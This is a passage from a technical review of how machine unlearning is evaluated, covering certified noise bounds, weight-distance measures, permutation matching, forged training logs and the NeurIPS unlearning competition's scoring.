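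For (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε up to 1, Qiao and colleagues use the standard formula σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, this gives σ ≈ 3.8Δ for each weight. Across d weights, the noise has a total length of about σ√d, which is about 335Δ for a logistic regression with 7,850 weights and would be about 12,500Δ for a face classifier with eleven million. The noise thus moves the model hundreds or thousands of times further than the error it hides. A certified model can be very far from any particular retrained model, but the certificate still holds because the retrained models in the comparison carry the same noise.

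That noise reduces accuracy. Sekhari and others measured the effect by *deletion capacity*, the number of examples a method can remove before accuracy suffers. One way to unlearn is to train with differential privacy from the start, so that no example has much influence. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined how many deletions that approach can support, and the number falls as the model grows. Sekhari's method did better. Its guaranteed capacity shrank only as 1/d^(1/4), where d is the number of weights, which is a factor of about 58 at eleven million weights. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) has since proved a capacity that does not depend on d when the forget set resembles the rest of the data.

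The assumptions are a bigger obstacle than the noise. The standard proofs require the loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least a minimum curvature everywhere. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theoretical work it cites on certified unlearning assumes convexity, and explains that strong convexity gives the loss a unique minimum. There is then only one retrained model to aim for. A neural network's loss cannot be strongly convex, because reordering the hidden units of a good network gives an equally good network with different weights. The Newton step is also impractical for large networks, because the Hessian of a network with eleven million weights has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, or some 480 terabytes at four bytes each.

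Qiao and colleagues avoid the Hessian by tracking how removing each training example would have changed the rest of the training run. This gives one correction vector per example, and unlearning means adding that vector and some noise. In their test on handwritten digits, with 20% of the data to forget, logistic regression lost 0.25 percentage points of accuracy compared with retraining, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. A small convolutional network with 21,840 weights lost 2.25 points, but at ε = 100 and δ = 0.1. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³, the inequalities at that setting can hold even if a test can practically always tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The certificate for the network therefore guarantees almost nothing, although the method may well have unlearned the data.

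More recent methods for neural networks mostly use noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, according to the survey *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026). Earlier proofs of this kind did not require convexity, but they still needed a smoothness constant, a limit on how fast the gradient can change, to set the noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this excludes modern networks, whose smoothness constants are hard to compute. It replaces the assumption with clipping, which shortens any vector longer than a set length C, so two clipped vectors are never more than 2C apart, regardless of the loss. This gives a distance bound without any theory of the network, but the bound is conservative, and a looser bound requires more noise. It can help to fit the shape of the noise to the Hessian, as *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified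 Unlearning* (2026) does. Its method allows the original and retrained models to be arbitrarily far apart, but still requires a uniformly convex penalty on the weights.

### Finding a small difference among ten million weights

Without a proof, one has to compare samples of unlearned and retrained models, and in weight space that can fail even when the two distributions differ substantially. Suppose that each model has ten million weights, that both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every weight, and that their means differ by 0.001σ in each one. Any single weight provides almost no information about which distribution a model came from. Across all the weights, however, the distance between the means is 0.001σ × √10,000,000 ≈ 3.16σ, and the KL divergence is 3.16²/2 ≈ 5. Someone who knew both means could project a model onto the line between them, check which mean was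 closer, and identify the model's distribution correctly about 94% of the time.

An evaluator has to estimate the means. With 512 models from each side, as in the NeurIPS competition, the estimated difference in one weight has a standard error of σ√(2/512) = 0.0625σ, more than sixty times the true difference. Across ten million weights, these errors form a vector about 198σ long, while the true difference is 3.2σ long. The estimated direction is therefore almost at right angles to the true one, and projecting new models onto it would identify them correctly about 51% of the time. The evaluator would need about two million models from each side to make the error as small as the true difference.

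Detecting that the distributions differ is easier than finding where they differ. One test compares the squared distance between the two sample averages with the value expected by chance. With 512 models, the real difference adds about 10σ² to that squared distance, but chance alone makes it vary by about 17σ², so the test would usually miss the difference. With 5,000 models per side, the chance variation drops below 2σ² and the difference becomes clear. However, the test relies on knowing σ and on the weights being independent Gaussians, while the weights of trained networks are more complicated and include reordered copies of the same network.

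Comparing outputs avoids the problem by reducing each model to a few numbers. If an output varied along the line between the two centres, its distributions for the two kinds of model would be 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a few dozen models would be enough to distinguish them. An output that varied only at right angles to that line would have the same distribution for both kinds, so no number of samples could distinguish them.

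### How many weight settings fit the same outputs

The face classifier produces ten scores per photograph, so requiring an unlearned model to match a particular retrained model's scores on 500 forgotten photographs imposes 5,000 equations on about eleven million weights. In a linear approximation of the network near the retrained model, a small change to the weights leaves all these scores unchanged if it satisfies 5,000 linear equations, which rule out at most 5,000 independent directions. Except in special cases, the solutions form a surface with at least 10,995,000 dimensions, so 99.95% of the directions in weight space stay free.

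Testing on more data reduces the number of free directions only slightly. If the 500 photographs are 2% of the training set, matching the scores on the whole set gives 250,000 equations and still leaves about 98% of the directions free. Rescaling symmetries, which leave all outputs unchanged, account for only one direction per hidden unit, and a classifier of this kind has thousands of units and millions of weights. Unless hidden symmetries are very extensive, most of the free directions change the outputs on some photograph outside the test.

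The count proves that matching outputs on a finite set cannot force the weights to match, but it is not evidence that the free directions hold traces of the forgotten faces. An unlearning method starts from the original model and usually stops nearby, rather than picking a random point on the surface, and only experiments can show whether traces survive where it stops.

### Forged training records

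Two models with identical weights may have been trained on different data, so deleting the same example can require different results. In the one-number age model, training on all five people gives w = 40, but so does training on two people aged 20 and 60. If the 60-year-old asks for deletion, retraining gives 35 in the first case and 20 in the second. Someone who has only the trained model and the example to forget cannot know which is right. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that several standard learning algorithms have this problem, and conclude that models may need to store more about their training data than usual to forget parts of it later. The Newton step succeeds because it also receives n and the Hessian.

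Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that if the same weights can come from training with or without a data point, no property of the weights can show that a model has unlearned it. They imagine a dishonest company that keeps a log of its training run, listing the model's weights at every step and the batch of examples used to reach the next step. An auditor can repeat any step and check that the result matches the log within a small tolerance to allow for rounding. To fake unlearning, the company leaves all the weights unchanged and replaces each batch containing the deleted example with one that has nearly the same average gradient. The log then describes a run that never used the example, although the final model is the same. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

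The age model allows a perfect forgery. For any w, the average gradient is w − 40 both on all five ages and on only the people aged 30 and 50. The company can therefore take a log in which every step used all five people, claim that every step used only those two, and pass any audit with zero error.

Real examples rarely cancel so neatly, but large random batches from the same population all give nearly the same step, because the variance of a batch's average gradient is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 as the batch size grows. They tested forgery on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. For a step that used the deleted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose step came closest to the logged weights. With batches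 of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It was still below 10⁻⁴ when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, which suggests that a company could claim to have forgotten nearly the whole training set.

This defeats any definition on which a model has unlearned if its weights *could* have come from training without the data, because the company would meet that definition by doing nothing. It is a weaker objection to (ε, δ)-unlearning, which depends on how probable the weights are under a fixed training procedure. Honest retraining of the age model uses all four remaining people and returns 35, never 40. Thudi and colleagues reply that one could choose batches so that the two distributions agree, but that changes the training procedure, which the definition can forbid. Their argument does show that nobody can prove from one set of final weights which procedure produced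 it.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) dispute that forging works in practice. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* they give conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same weights, and which are quick to check at any training step. Every step they sampled met the conditions, including steps the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They also found that the small errors in approximate forgeries grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. An auditor who demanded zero error would therefore catch these forgeries.

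Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider zero error unrealistic, because honest recomputation doesn't always achieve it. When they repeated a training step on the same graphics processor, LeNet's weights changed by about 10⁻⁸, and the largest discrepancy for any of their four networks was about 10⁻⁶ at standard precision. At standard precision and in float16, a lower-precision number format, forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times larger than those from honest recomputation. In bfloat16, which is even less precise, they were about 100 times larger. An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would reject all of these. The hardest forgeries to detect replaced only one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16. Their error was sometimes about the same size as the rounding error in honest recomputation.

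Choosing the tolerance is harder when the auditor lacks the original hardware. Suliman and colleagues found that honest runs on two processor models differed by up to 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who insisted on 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest company. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶, however, would be about as large as the errors Thudi and colleagues reported for their best forgeries, though the batch sizes differed.

A forger could also invent new examples instead of searching for existing ones. Suliman and colleagues show that for fully connected networks this means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Few solutions are valid images with pixel values in the allowed range, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that as the tolerance shrinks, the share of possible data that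 could replace a given example approaches zero. A forger would have to use highly unusual examples, which statistical checks could detect. This is consistent with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, who fix the tolerance and let the batches grow.

All of these replies assume that the auditor can see the log. An auditor who has only the final weights has no steps to repeat, and one who has only the outputs has even less evidence. Thudi and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify the unlearning procedure itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation. Certified removal needs the same scrutiny, because its guarantee holds only if the company took the Newton step and drew the noise at random, and nobody can confirm that from the final weights.

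## Experiments that measure distance to a retrained model

*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi et al.) argues that researchers should aim for a small verification error, which is the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models, because a small value also implies success by many other measures.

### The case for verification error

Their proof compares pairs of training runs that start from the same initial weights. The first run trains on all the data in some order, one example at a time. The second follows the same order but skips the deleted example each time it comes up. An unlearning method then adds a correction to the first run's final weights, which may depend only on the initial weights and the order of the data. Rounding errors add noise to the final weights of every run, and the proof assumes that they affect both runs in the same way.

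Let v be the distance that remains between the two end points after the correction, ignoring rounding and averaged over all possible orders. Write p_u and p_r for the probability densities of the unlearned and the retrained weights. Then, for every weight setting w,

|p_u(w) − p_r(w)| ≤ K × v

where K is the steepest slope of the rounding errors' density. A limit on the largest gap between two densities also limits the other standard distances between them, so a small v means a good result on a whole family of weight measures.

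The limit is very loose, though. Suppose the rounding errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each weight. Neither density can exceed that Gaussian's peak, so the two can never differ by more than the peak. The limit K × v therefore adds information only when it is below the peak, which requires v to be less than about 1.65σ. But two runs that differ only in rounding already end about σ√(2d) apart, where d is the number of weights. For a face classifier with eleven million weights, that is about 4,700σ, so nobody could confirm by measurement that a method had made v small enough for the limit to matter. The theorem is a reason to prefer smaller verification errors, but it isn't a usable guarantee.

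### Unlearning error, a proxy that needs no retraining

Thudi and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate verification error without the retrained model. Each training step subtracts the learning rate times a gradient, which equals its value at the initial weights w₀ plus corrections for how far the weights have since moved. The deleted example's gradient at w₀ enters once per epoch (one pass through the data) and is the same each time, so computing it once is enough to add all the copies back. Their unlearning method, *single-gradient unlearning*, does this but leaves the corrections in place. The deleted example influences those corrections too, because it changed the weights at which training computed every later gradient, but with batches of one example, removing that influence would take at least as much computation as training again.

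*Unlearning error* estimates the size of what the method leaves behind:

e = η² × (‖w_t − w₀‖ / t) × λ × (t² − t)/2

- η is the learning rate. It appears squared because the largest corrections combine two training steps.
- ‖w_t − w₀‖ / t is the distance between the first and last weights, divided by the number of steps t.
- λ is the average, over the run, of the Hessian's largest singular value, which measures how sharply the loss curves. With no curvature the gradients would be the same everywhere, and adding them back would be exact.
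- (t² − t)/2 is the number of pairs of an earlier and a later step.

Across 160 training settings, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.81 for amnesiac machine learning, a method that logs every update during training and later undoes those that involved the deleted example.

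The unlearning error e can be computed before unlearning anything, because its formula doesn't depend on the deleted example or the unlearning method. It therefore measures how hard a training run is to undo. Two methods applied to the same model get the same unlearning error, even if one works and the other does nothing. The formula also motivates a training penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point, w₀, to make models easier to unlearn. On DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, a moderate penalty cut verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 with accuracy unchanged at about 92%. But a network that stayed at w₀ would learn nothing, even though its unlearning error would be zero. On an image network, the strongest penalty cut unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%.

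The high correlations also come from an easy setting. For the 160 comparisons, Thudi and colleagues first trained each network on the whole dataset for 10 to 80 epochs. They then trained it further on a sequence of batches, and made the "retrained" model by repeating only this last stretch without its first batch. The two models therefore shared their starting point and the order of their data, and the "retrained" model had already seen the deleted examples during the earlier epochs.

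### Verification error and membership inference

If verification error fully measured unlearning, a model closer to the retrained one should show less sign of having trained on the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues tested this on 27 triplets, each with an original, a retrained and an unlearned model. The triplets covered two types of image network and various batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths, and the unlearning method was amnesiac machine learning. For each triplet, they recorded the verification error and the unlearned model's *privacy risk score* for the deleted example, which uses the model's outputs to estimate the probability that the example was in the training data.

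The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. It would have been positive if the measures agreed. With 27 triplets, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

This result is weaker evidence against verification error than it looks. The test pools models trained with different settings, and L2 distances are hard to compare across settings. It also uses only the unlearned model's score. A retrained model can get a high score for an example it never saw, and a perfect unlearning method would reproduce that score at zero distance from the retrained model. Correlating verification error with the difference between the two models' scores would have been fairer. But a second result from the same paper doesn't depend on pooling architectures. The penalty that greatly reduced verification error had no consistent effect on the privacy risk score, while single-gradient unlearning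 roughly halved the score without any penalty.

Networks can also behave differently when the distance between them is very small. Goel and colleagues prove that, for any distance, however small, there are two networks within that distance of each other that have almost equal test error, but one is far easier for an adversary to fool, and their accuracy gaps between groups of people differ greatly. This is consistent with the continuity of outputs, because a classifier's decision depends only on which score is highest, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse the decision when scores are nearly tied. The theorem shows only that such differences are possible, since the scores of trained networks are usually further apart.

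### How far apart retrained models land

To interpret a verification error of 700, one needs to know how far apart two retrained models would be. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. Pairs of ResNet20, a small image network, ended 711 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 16 over five trials. Pairs of VGG11, a larger network, ended 800 apart.

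These distances are the noise floor for verification error. An unlearned ResNet20 at a distance of 711 from a retrained one would be as close as a second retrained model, so its distance would be no reason to reject it. But the original model would probably be at about the same distance if it used another seed. It would differ from the retrained model in all the ways that two retrained models differ, plus whatever a 2% change in the data adds. A method that did nothing would then score about as well as retraining.

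*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a scheme for checking logs of training runs, handles a related problem of scale by dividing each distance by the average distance between two unrelated models with the same architecture and dataset. Dividing verification errors in the same way would make them easier to interpret. But the original model, before any unlearning, could still score close to 1, so experiments would need to report its distance as well.

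The natural remedy is to remove the randomness by giving both runs the same seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how much each source of randomness contributes, using predictions instead of weight distances. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They then counted how often two of the resulting networks gave different answers to the same test image:

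| What differed between runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the graphics library | 10.5% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% |
| All the usual sources together | 10.7% |

The networks were about 90% accurate, so a disagreement rate above 10% is large. The one-bit change was the smallest that the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, yet it had as much effect as redrawing all the initial weights. In a purely linear model, a one-bit change left the whole training path almost exactly the same. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

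Fixing the seed therefore makes runs identical only if the arithmetic is also exactly repeatable. By default it isn't, as *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) also notes about audits of training logs. Summers and Dinneen could switch off the rounding noise in their library, which reduced speed by about 15%. But in unlearning, exact arithmetic cannot make the runs identical, because the retrained model must see different data.

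### Linear mode connectivity

Distance alone does not reveal whether two runs have found different solutions or slightly different versions of the same one. A common test is to blend their weights, as in the study of fifty number-theory networks. If ℓ(θ) is the loss at weights θ, the *barrier* between θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α)ℓ(θ₂)]

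The two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is close to zero. Researchers often say that such networks lie in the same basin, a region of low loss with no ridge across it. The four-weight network and its swapped copy are not linearly mode connected. If the loss is half the squared error at x = 1, with a target of 6, both networks have zero loss, but the network halfway between them outputs 2, so the barrier is (6 − 2)²/2 = 8.

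*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) uses the barrier to study randomness in training. It makes two copies of a partly trained network, finishes training them with different data orders and random image alterations, and measures the barrier between the results. Copies made early in training end in different basins, while copies made later stay connected.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the experiment sharper by removing all the noise from training. They changed one copy slightly, once, and then trained both copies on identical data in identical order. On ResNet20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and after the halfway point only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights still mattered. (In the experiments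 of Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, noise that began after 50 of 500 epochs still produced nearly the full variation in accuracy. But that noise continued to the end of training, and two networks in one basin can still disagree on individual examples.)

The data people ask to have deleted was usually in the training set from the first epoch, so retraining without it changes the run from the start, when training is most sensitive. Even with the same seed, the retrained model will probably end in a different basin from the original. In the 160 comparisons by Thudi and colleagues, the two runs separated only after at least ten epochs, when training is far more stable, so the correlations they found may not hold for a model retrained from scratch.

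The order of the training data also affects unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two models trained on the same data in different orders, and proves that gradient ascent on the same forget set makes them diverge exponentially fast. After enough steps, at least one of them must be further from a given retrained model than any chosen tolerance. A method that uses the weights and the forget set, but not the training history, therefore can't reach the same target from both models.

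### Matching the units before measuring

*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) calls weight distance "common but flawed", partly because of permutation symmetry, and it compares outputs instead. An obvious reply is to put the units in the same order first and then measure. For models A and B, the distance minimised over permutations is

min over π of ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖

where π can be any reordering of the units in B's hidden layers. A model and its reordered copy are at distance zero by this measure.

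Finding the best π is hard. There are far too many reorderings to try, and the layers depend on one another, because changing the order in one layer changes which weights line up in the next. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, prove that with more than one hidden layer the problem is NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can promise to come within a fixed factor of the best answer (under the usual assumptions about such problems). Their *weight matching* algorithm looks for a good answer one layer at a time:

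1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Give every pair of units, one from A and one from B, a score: the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The calculation uses the current order of the neighbouring layers.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist. Reorder B's layer accordingly.
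5. Go through the remaining layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

Because reordering preserves length, raising the total score is the same as lowering the distance. The procedure needs no data, always stops, and usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

The algorithm needs only one round on the four-weight network. Let A be the original, with incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 1), and let B be the swapped copy. A's first unit scores 2 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 1 with B's first unit and 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 with B's second. A's second unit scores 2 with B's first and 1 with B's second. Pairing the units crosswise gives a total of 15, while keeping the existing order gives 2, so the algorithm undoes the swap and the distance falls from 5.1 to zero. If B is instead the copy rescaled by 10, the existing order already has the higher score and the distance stays at 18.2.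 Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling and other symmetries remain.

Weight matching works well for combining networks, its original purpose. Ainsworth and colleagues used it to show the first pair of independently trained ResNets with no barrier between them. *Model Merging* (2026) still presents it as a basic technique for averaging models, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses it to put the units of many networks in a common order before training another model to generate weights.

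As a repair for weight distance it does much less. Ito and colleagues measured the distance between independently trained networks before and after matching, with a later version of the algorithm that handles all layers at once:

| Network | Data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
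| Fully connected | Clothing images | 122 | 100 | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 81 | 65 | 20.3% | −0.03 |

After matching, the barriers are small or negative, so the networks share a basin or nearly do, but most of the distance between their weights remains. If the two ResNet20 weight vectors were equally long and at right angles before matching, a 7% reduction in distance leaves them about 82 degrees apart.

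Ito and colleagues explain this by splitting each layer's weight matrix into directions of different strength (its singular vectors). The strengths are almost the same in every trained copy, but the directions differ. Matching mainly lines up the few strongest directions, which affect the layer's output most. The many weak ones stay unaligned and account for much of the distance. L2 distance therefore mostly measures differences in parts of the weights that have little effect on what the network computes. A better search might find a closer match, since weight matching gives only an upper limit on the true minimum. But the reordering it finds already removes most of the barrier, so any further reduction in distance would have to come largely from directions that have little effect on the output.

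These measurements are for fully connected and convolutional networks. Transformers have more symmetries to undo, including changes of basis inside each attention head. These symmetries can stretch the weights, so if we minimise over them too, the minimum distance depends on which of A's equivalent versions is the reference, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

### When both models share an initialisation

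Reordering matters most for networks that start from different random weights. In many unlearning experiments, the original and retrained models start from the same weights, so each unit starts out the same in both. Kwok and colleagues tested whether such runs drift into reordered versions of the same solution. Weight matching did not lower the barriers between their diverged pairs, although it does help with networks that start from different weights. They conclude that the runs had probably learned different functions. They cannot rule out a better alignment, but the evidence suggests that reordering isn't the main obstacle when models share their initial weights.

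The evidence is mixed on whether weight distances are more informative for large models. They should be, because fine-tuning from a pretrained model is usually much more stable than training from scratch. But Kwok and colleagues found a strong relation between the L2 distance of two runs and the barrier between them in image networks trained from scratch, and little or none in fine-tuned language models, including BERT and OLMo. Longer pretraining even made some language models less stable during fine-tuning. So for the models that are hardest to retrain, a large distance between two fine-tuned copies is weak evidence about whether they share a basin.

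### Weight measures in current use

Researchers still report distances to a retrained model. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) built *SUPREME*, a framework for testing unlearning methods on images. One of its measures is called "layer-wise distance" but is actually the L2 distance over all the weights, also known as verification error. They tested on photographs of 105 celebrities, deleting one celebrity at a time, and averaged the results over five celebrities and ten seeds. They used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) that started from pretrained weights.

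The accuracy gap in the table is the unlearned model's accuracy on new photographs of the deleted celebrity minus the retrained model's, in percentage points. The ideal gap is zero, meaning that the unlearned model, like the retrained one, never recognises that person.

| Method | ResNet18 gap | ResNet18 distance | ViT gap | ViT distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 29.2 | 31.52 | 0.0 | 105.3 |
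| Bad Teacher | 0.3 | 31.72 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| UNSIR | 89.4 | 32.25 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 31.98 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 2.0 | 31.55 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
| Loss-free version of the same | 0.0 | 31.56 | 0.0 | 86.8 |

On ResNet18, the model unlearned with UNSIR still recognised the deleted person 89% of the time, while the one unlearned with random relabelling never did. Yet their distances to the retrained model differed by less than 1%, about as much as a single method's distance varies between seeds. Fine-tuning had the smallest distance but the second-worst gap.

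The likely reason is that every method stayed close to the original model, which was about 31 or 32 from the retrained one. If the original was 31.5 away, a method that moved the weights by 7 in an unrelated direction would raise the distance only to √(31.5² + 7²) ≈ 32.3. This explanation is a guess, because Andreou and colleagues do not report the original model's distance or the distance between two retrained models.

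On the ViT the distances do vary, but they reflect damage to the model more than forgetting. The three methods with distances above 60 lost the most accuracy on the other celebrities, including a 23-point loss for fine-tuning. Bad Teacher has the smallest distance, but its model still recognised the deleted person 18% of the time. Verification error can therefore detect a badly damaged ViT, but testing accuracy on the other celebrities would also have detected the damage.

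Some papers avoid the ordering problem by comparing histograms. They sort the weights of a model, or of one layer, into bins by value, and compute the KL divergence between the unlearned and the retrained model's histograms. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) did this for the last layer of GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights. The divergence was 1,176,792 after gradient ascent, which had clearly distorted the layer, but only 425 and 4,174 after two methods that use the curvature of the loss. These numbers are far too large for histograms whose bars sum to one, so presumably only their ranking is meaningful.

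A histogram of this kind is easy to confuse with the distributions in the definition of unlearning, but it shows how the weights vary within a single model, while those distributions describe how whole models vary from one training run to the next. The histogram ignores the order of the units, but only because it ignores the position of every weight. Exchanging the incoming and outgoing weights of the four-weight network, to give (3, 1) and (2, −1), leaves the histogram the same but lowers f(1) from 6 to 5 and f(−1) from 1 to 0. Randomly shuffling all eleven million weights of a face classifier would also leave its histogram unchanged, but would destroy its ability to classify faces by age. Conversely, the copy rescaled by 10 has a different histogram but computes the same function.

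In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) still include a histogram divergence among their measures. They caution that a low divergence does not establish that two models have the same weights or compute the same function, and they report it alongside tests of the models' predictions.

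## Experiments that compare predictions with those of retrained models

The simplest comparison of predictions is the *accuracy gap*, the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. It requires only one retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues describe it as arguably the most common measure in the literature, and Vahedifar and colleagues still use it as their primary measure. On the face classifier, the model fine-tuned on the retain set had 93.6% accuracy on the forget set and the retrained model had 85.6%, so the accuracy gap is 8 points.

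An unlearned model can have an accuracy gap of zero and still make different predictions from the retrained model. Suppose the forget set has 500 photographs and each model classifies 428 of them correctly. Their 72 errors could all be on different photographs, so the models would disagree on 144. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a correct answer given with 40% confidence counts the same as one given with 99.9%.

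Comparing all the predicted probabilities solves both problems. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) averages the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities over the forget set, and takes zero to mean that the models behave identically on that set. But two retrained models would also score above zero against each other, so a single comparison can't separate the forget set's remaining influence from ordinary variation between training runs.

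### How much retrained models differ on one example

Average accuracy hides most of the variation between retrained models' predictions. In *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) retrained an image network three times without a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 82.3% and varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. But in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two networks that differed only in their random seed classified more than one in ten test images differently. At that rate, two retrained models with almost the same accuracy would disagree on about 500 of the 5,000 forgotten images.

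Suppose that, for one forgotten photograph, a retrained model has 90% confidence in the correct age group and an unlearned model has 60%. This difference is unremarkable if other retrained models range from 50% to 95% on the photograph, but it is good evidence that the unlearning method went wrong if they range from 88% to 92%. Measuring the range requires repeated retraining, and the range for one photograph is a poor predictor of the range for another. When Triantafillou and colleagues plotted the confidence of many retrained and unlearned models on individual faces, the distributions for different faces had very different shapes. Pooling the faces would also let errors cancel, since a method that leaves the model too confident on some faces and not confident enough on others could look right on average.

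The original models vary as well. Papers often train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, compared eleven unlearning runs from one original with one run from each of eleven originals. If Z is the result of a run, such as accuracy on the forget set, and S is the seed used to train the original, then

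var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)]

The first term is the variation between originals, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs from the same original. Repeated runs from one original don't measure the first term. For a deterministic method the second term is zero, so repeated runs give identical results and make the method look more reliable than it is. Two deterministic methods, Selective Synaptic Dampening and its loss-free version, were especially sensitive to the choice of original. Lanyon and colleagues tested only one such original per dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

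### How the competition scored forgetting

The NeurIPS competition estimated two distributions for every forgotten face, one from unlearned models and one from retrained models. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train many original models on all the data and equally many retrained models on the retain set, each with its own seed.
2. Apply the unlearning method to each original model.
3. Show one forgotten photograph to all the unlearned and retrained models. Record each model's confidence p in the correct age group, rescaled to ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values near 1, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and makes the distribution more nearly Gaussian.
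4. Find the rule that best separates the two groups of numbers. A single threshold assigns everything above it to one group. A double threshold assigns everything between two values to the group with the narrower distribution.
5. Convert the rule's error rates into an estimate of ε.
6. Repeat for every forgotten photograph, convert each ε into points, and average them.

Step 5 rearranges the inequalities that (ε, δ)-unlearning imposes on anyone who tries to tell the two kinds of model apart. In terms of the same two error rates, FPR (unlearned models mistaken for retrained ones) and FNR (the reverse), the estimate is

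ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

Suppose the best rule has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, and δ = 0. The first expression is ln(0.9/0.2) = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50, and the second is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The estimate is the larger value, 2.08. If these were the true error rates, the method could not satisfy the definition with any smaller ε.

The organisers try many threshold rules and keep the largest ε, because a good unlearning method should withstand the best attack. If a rule makes no errors, ε is infinite. If only one of the two error rates is zero, they discard the rule because they assume the zero comes from having too few models. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest non-zero error rate is 1/512, so no finite estimate of ε can exceed ln 511, or about 6.2.

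The points halve with each 0.5 increase in ε. An example with ε below 0.5 gets one point, an example between 0.5 and 1 gets half a point, and the example above, at 2.08, gets a sixteenth. (This follows the paper's text, which numbers the bins from 1. Its formula starts from 0, which would double every score.) The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead, but many methods were equally bad on their worst example. The average number of points per example is the *forgetting score*. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied the forgetting score by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, once for the retain set and once for the test set. This lowered the final scores of methods that damaged the network.

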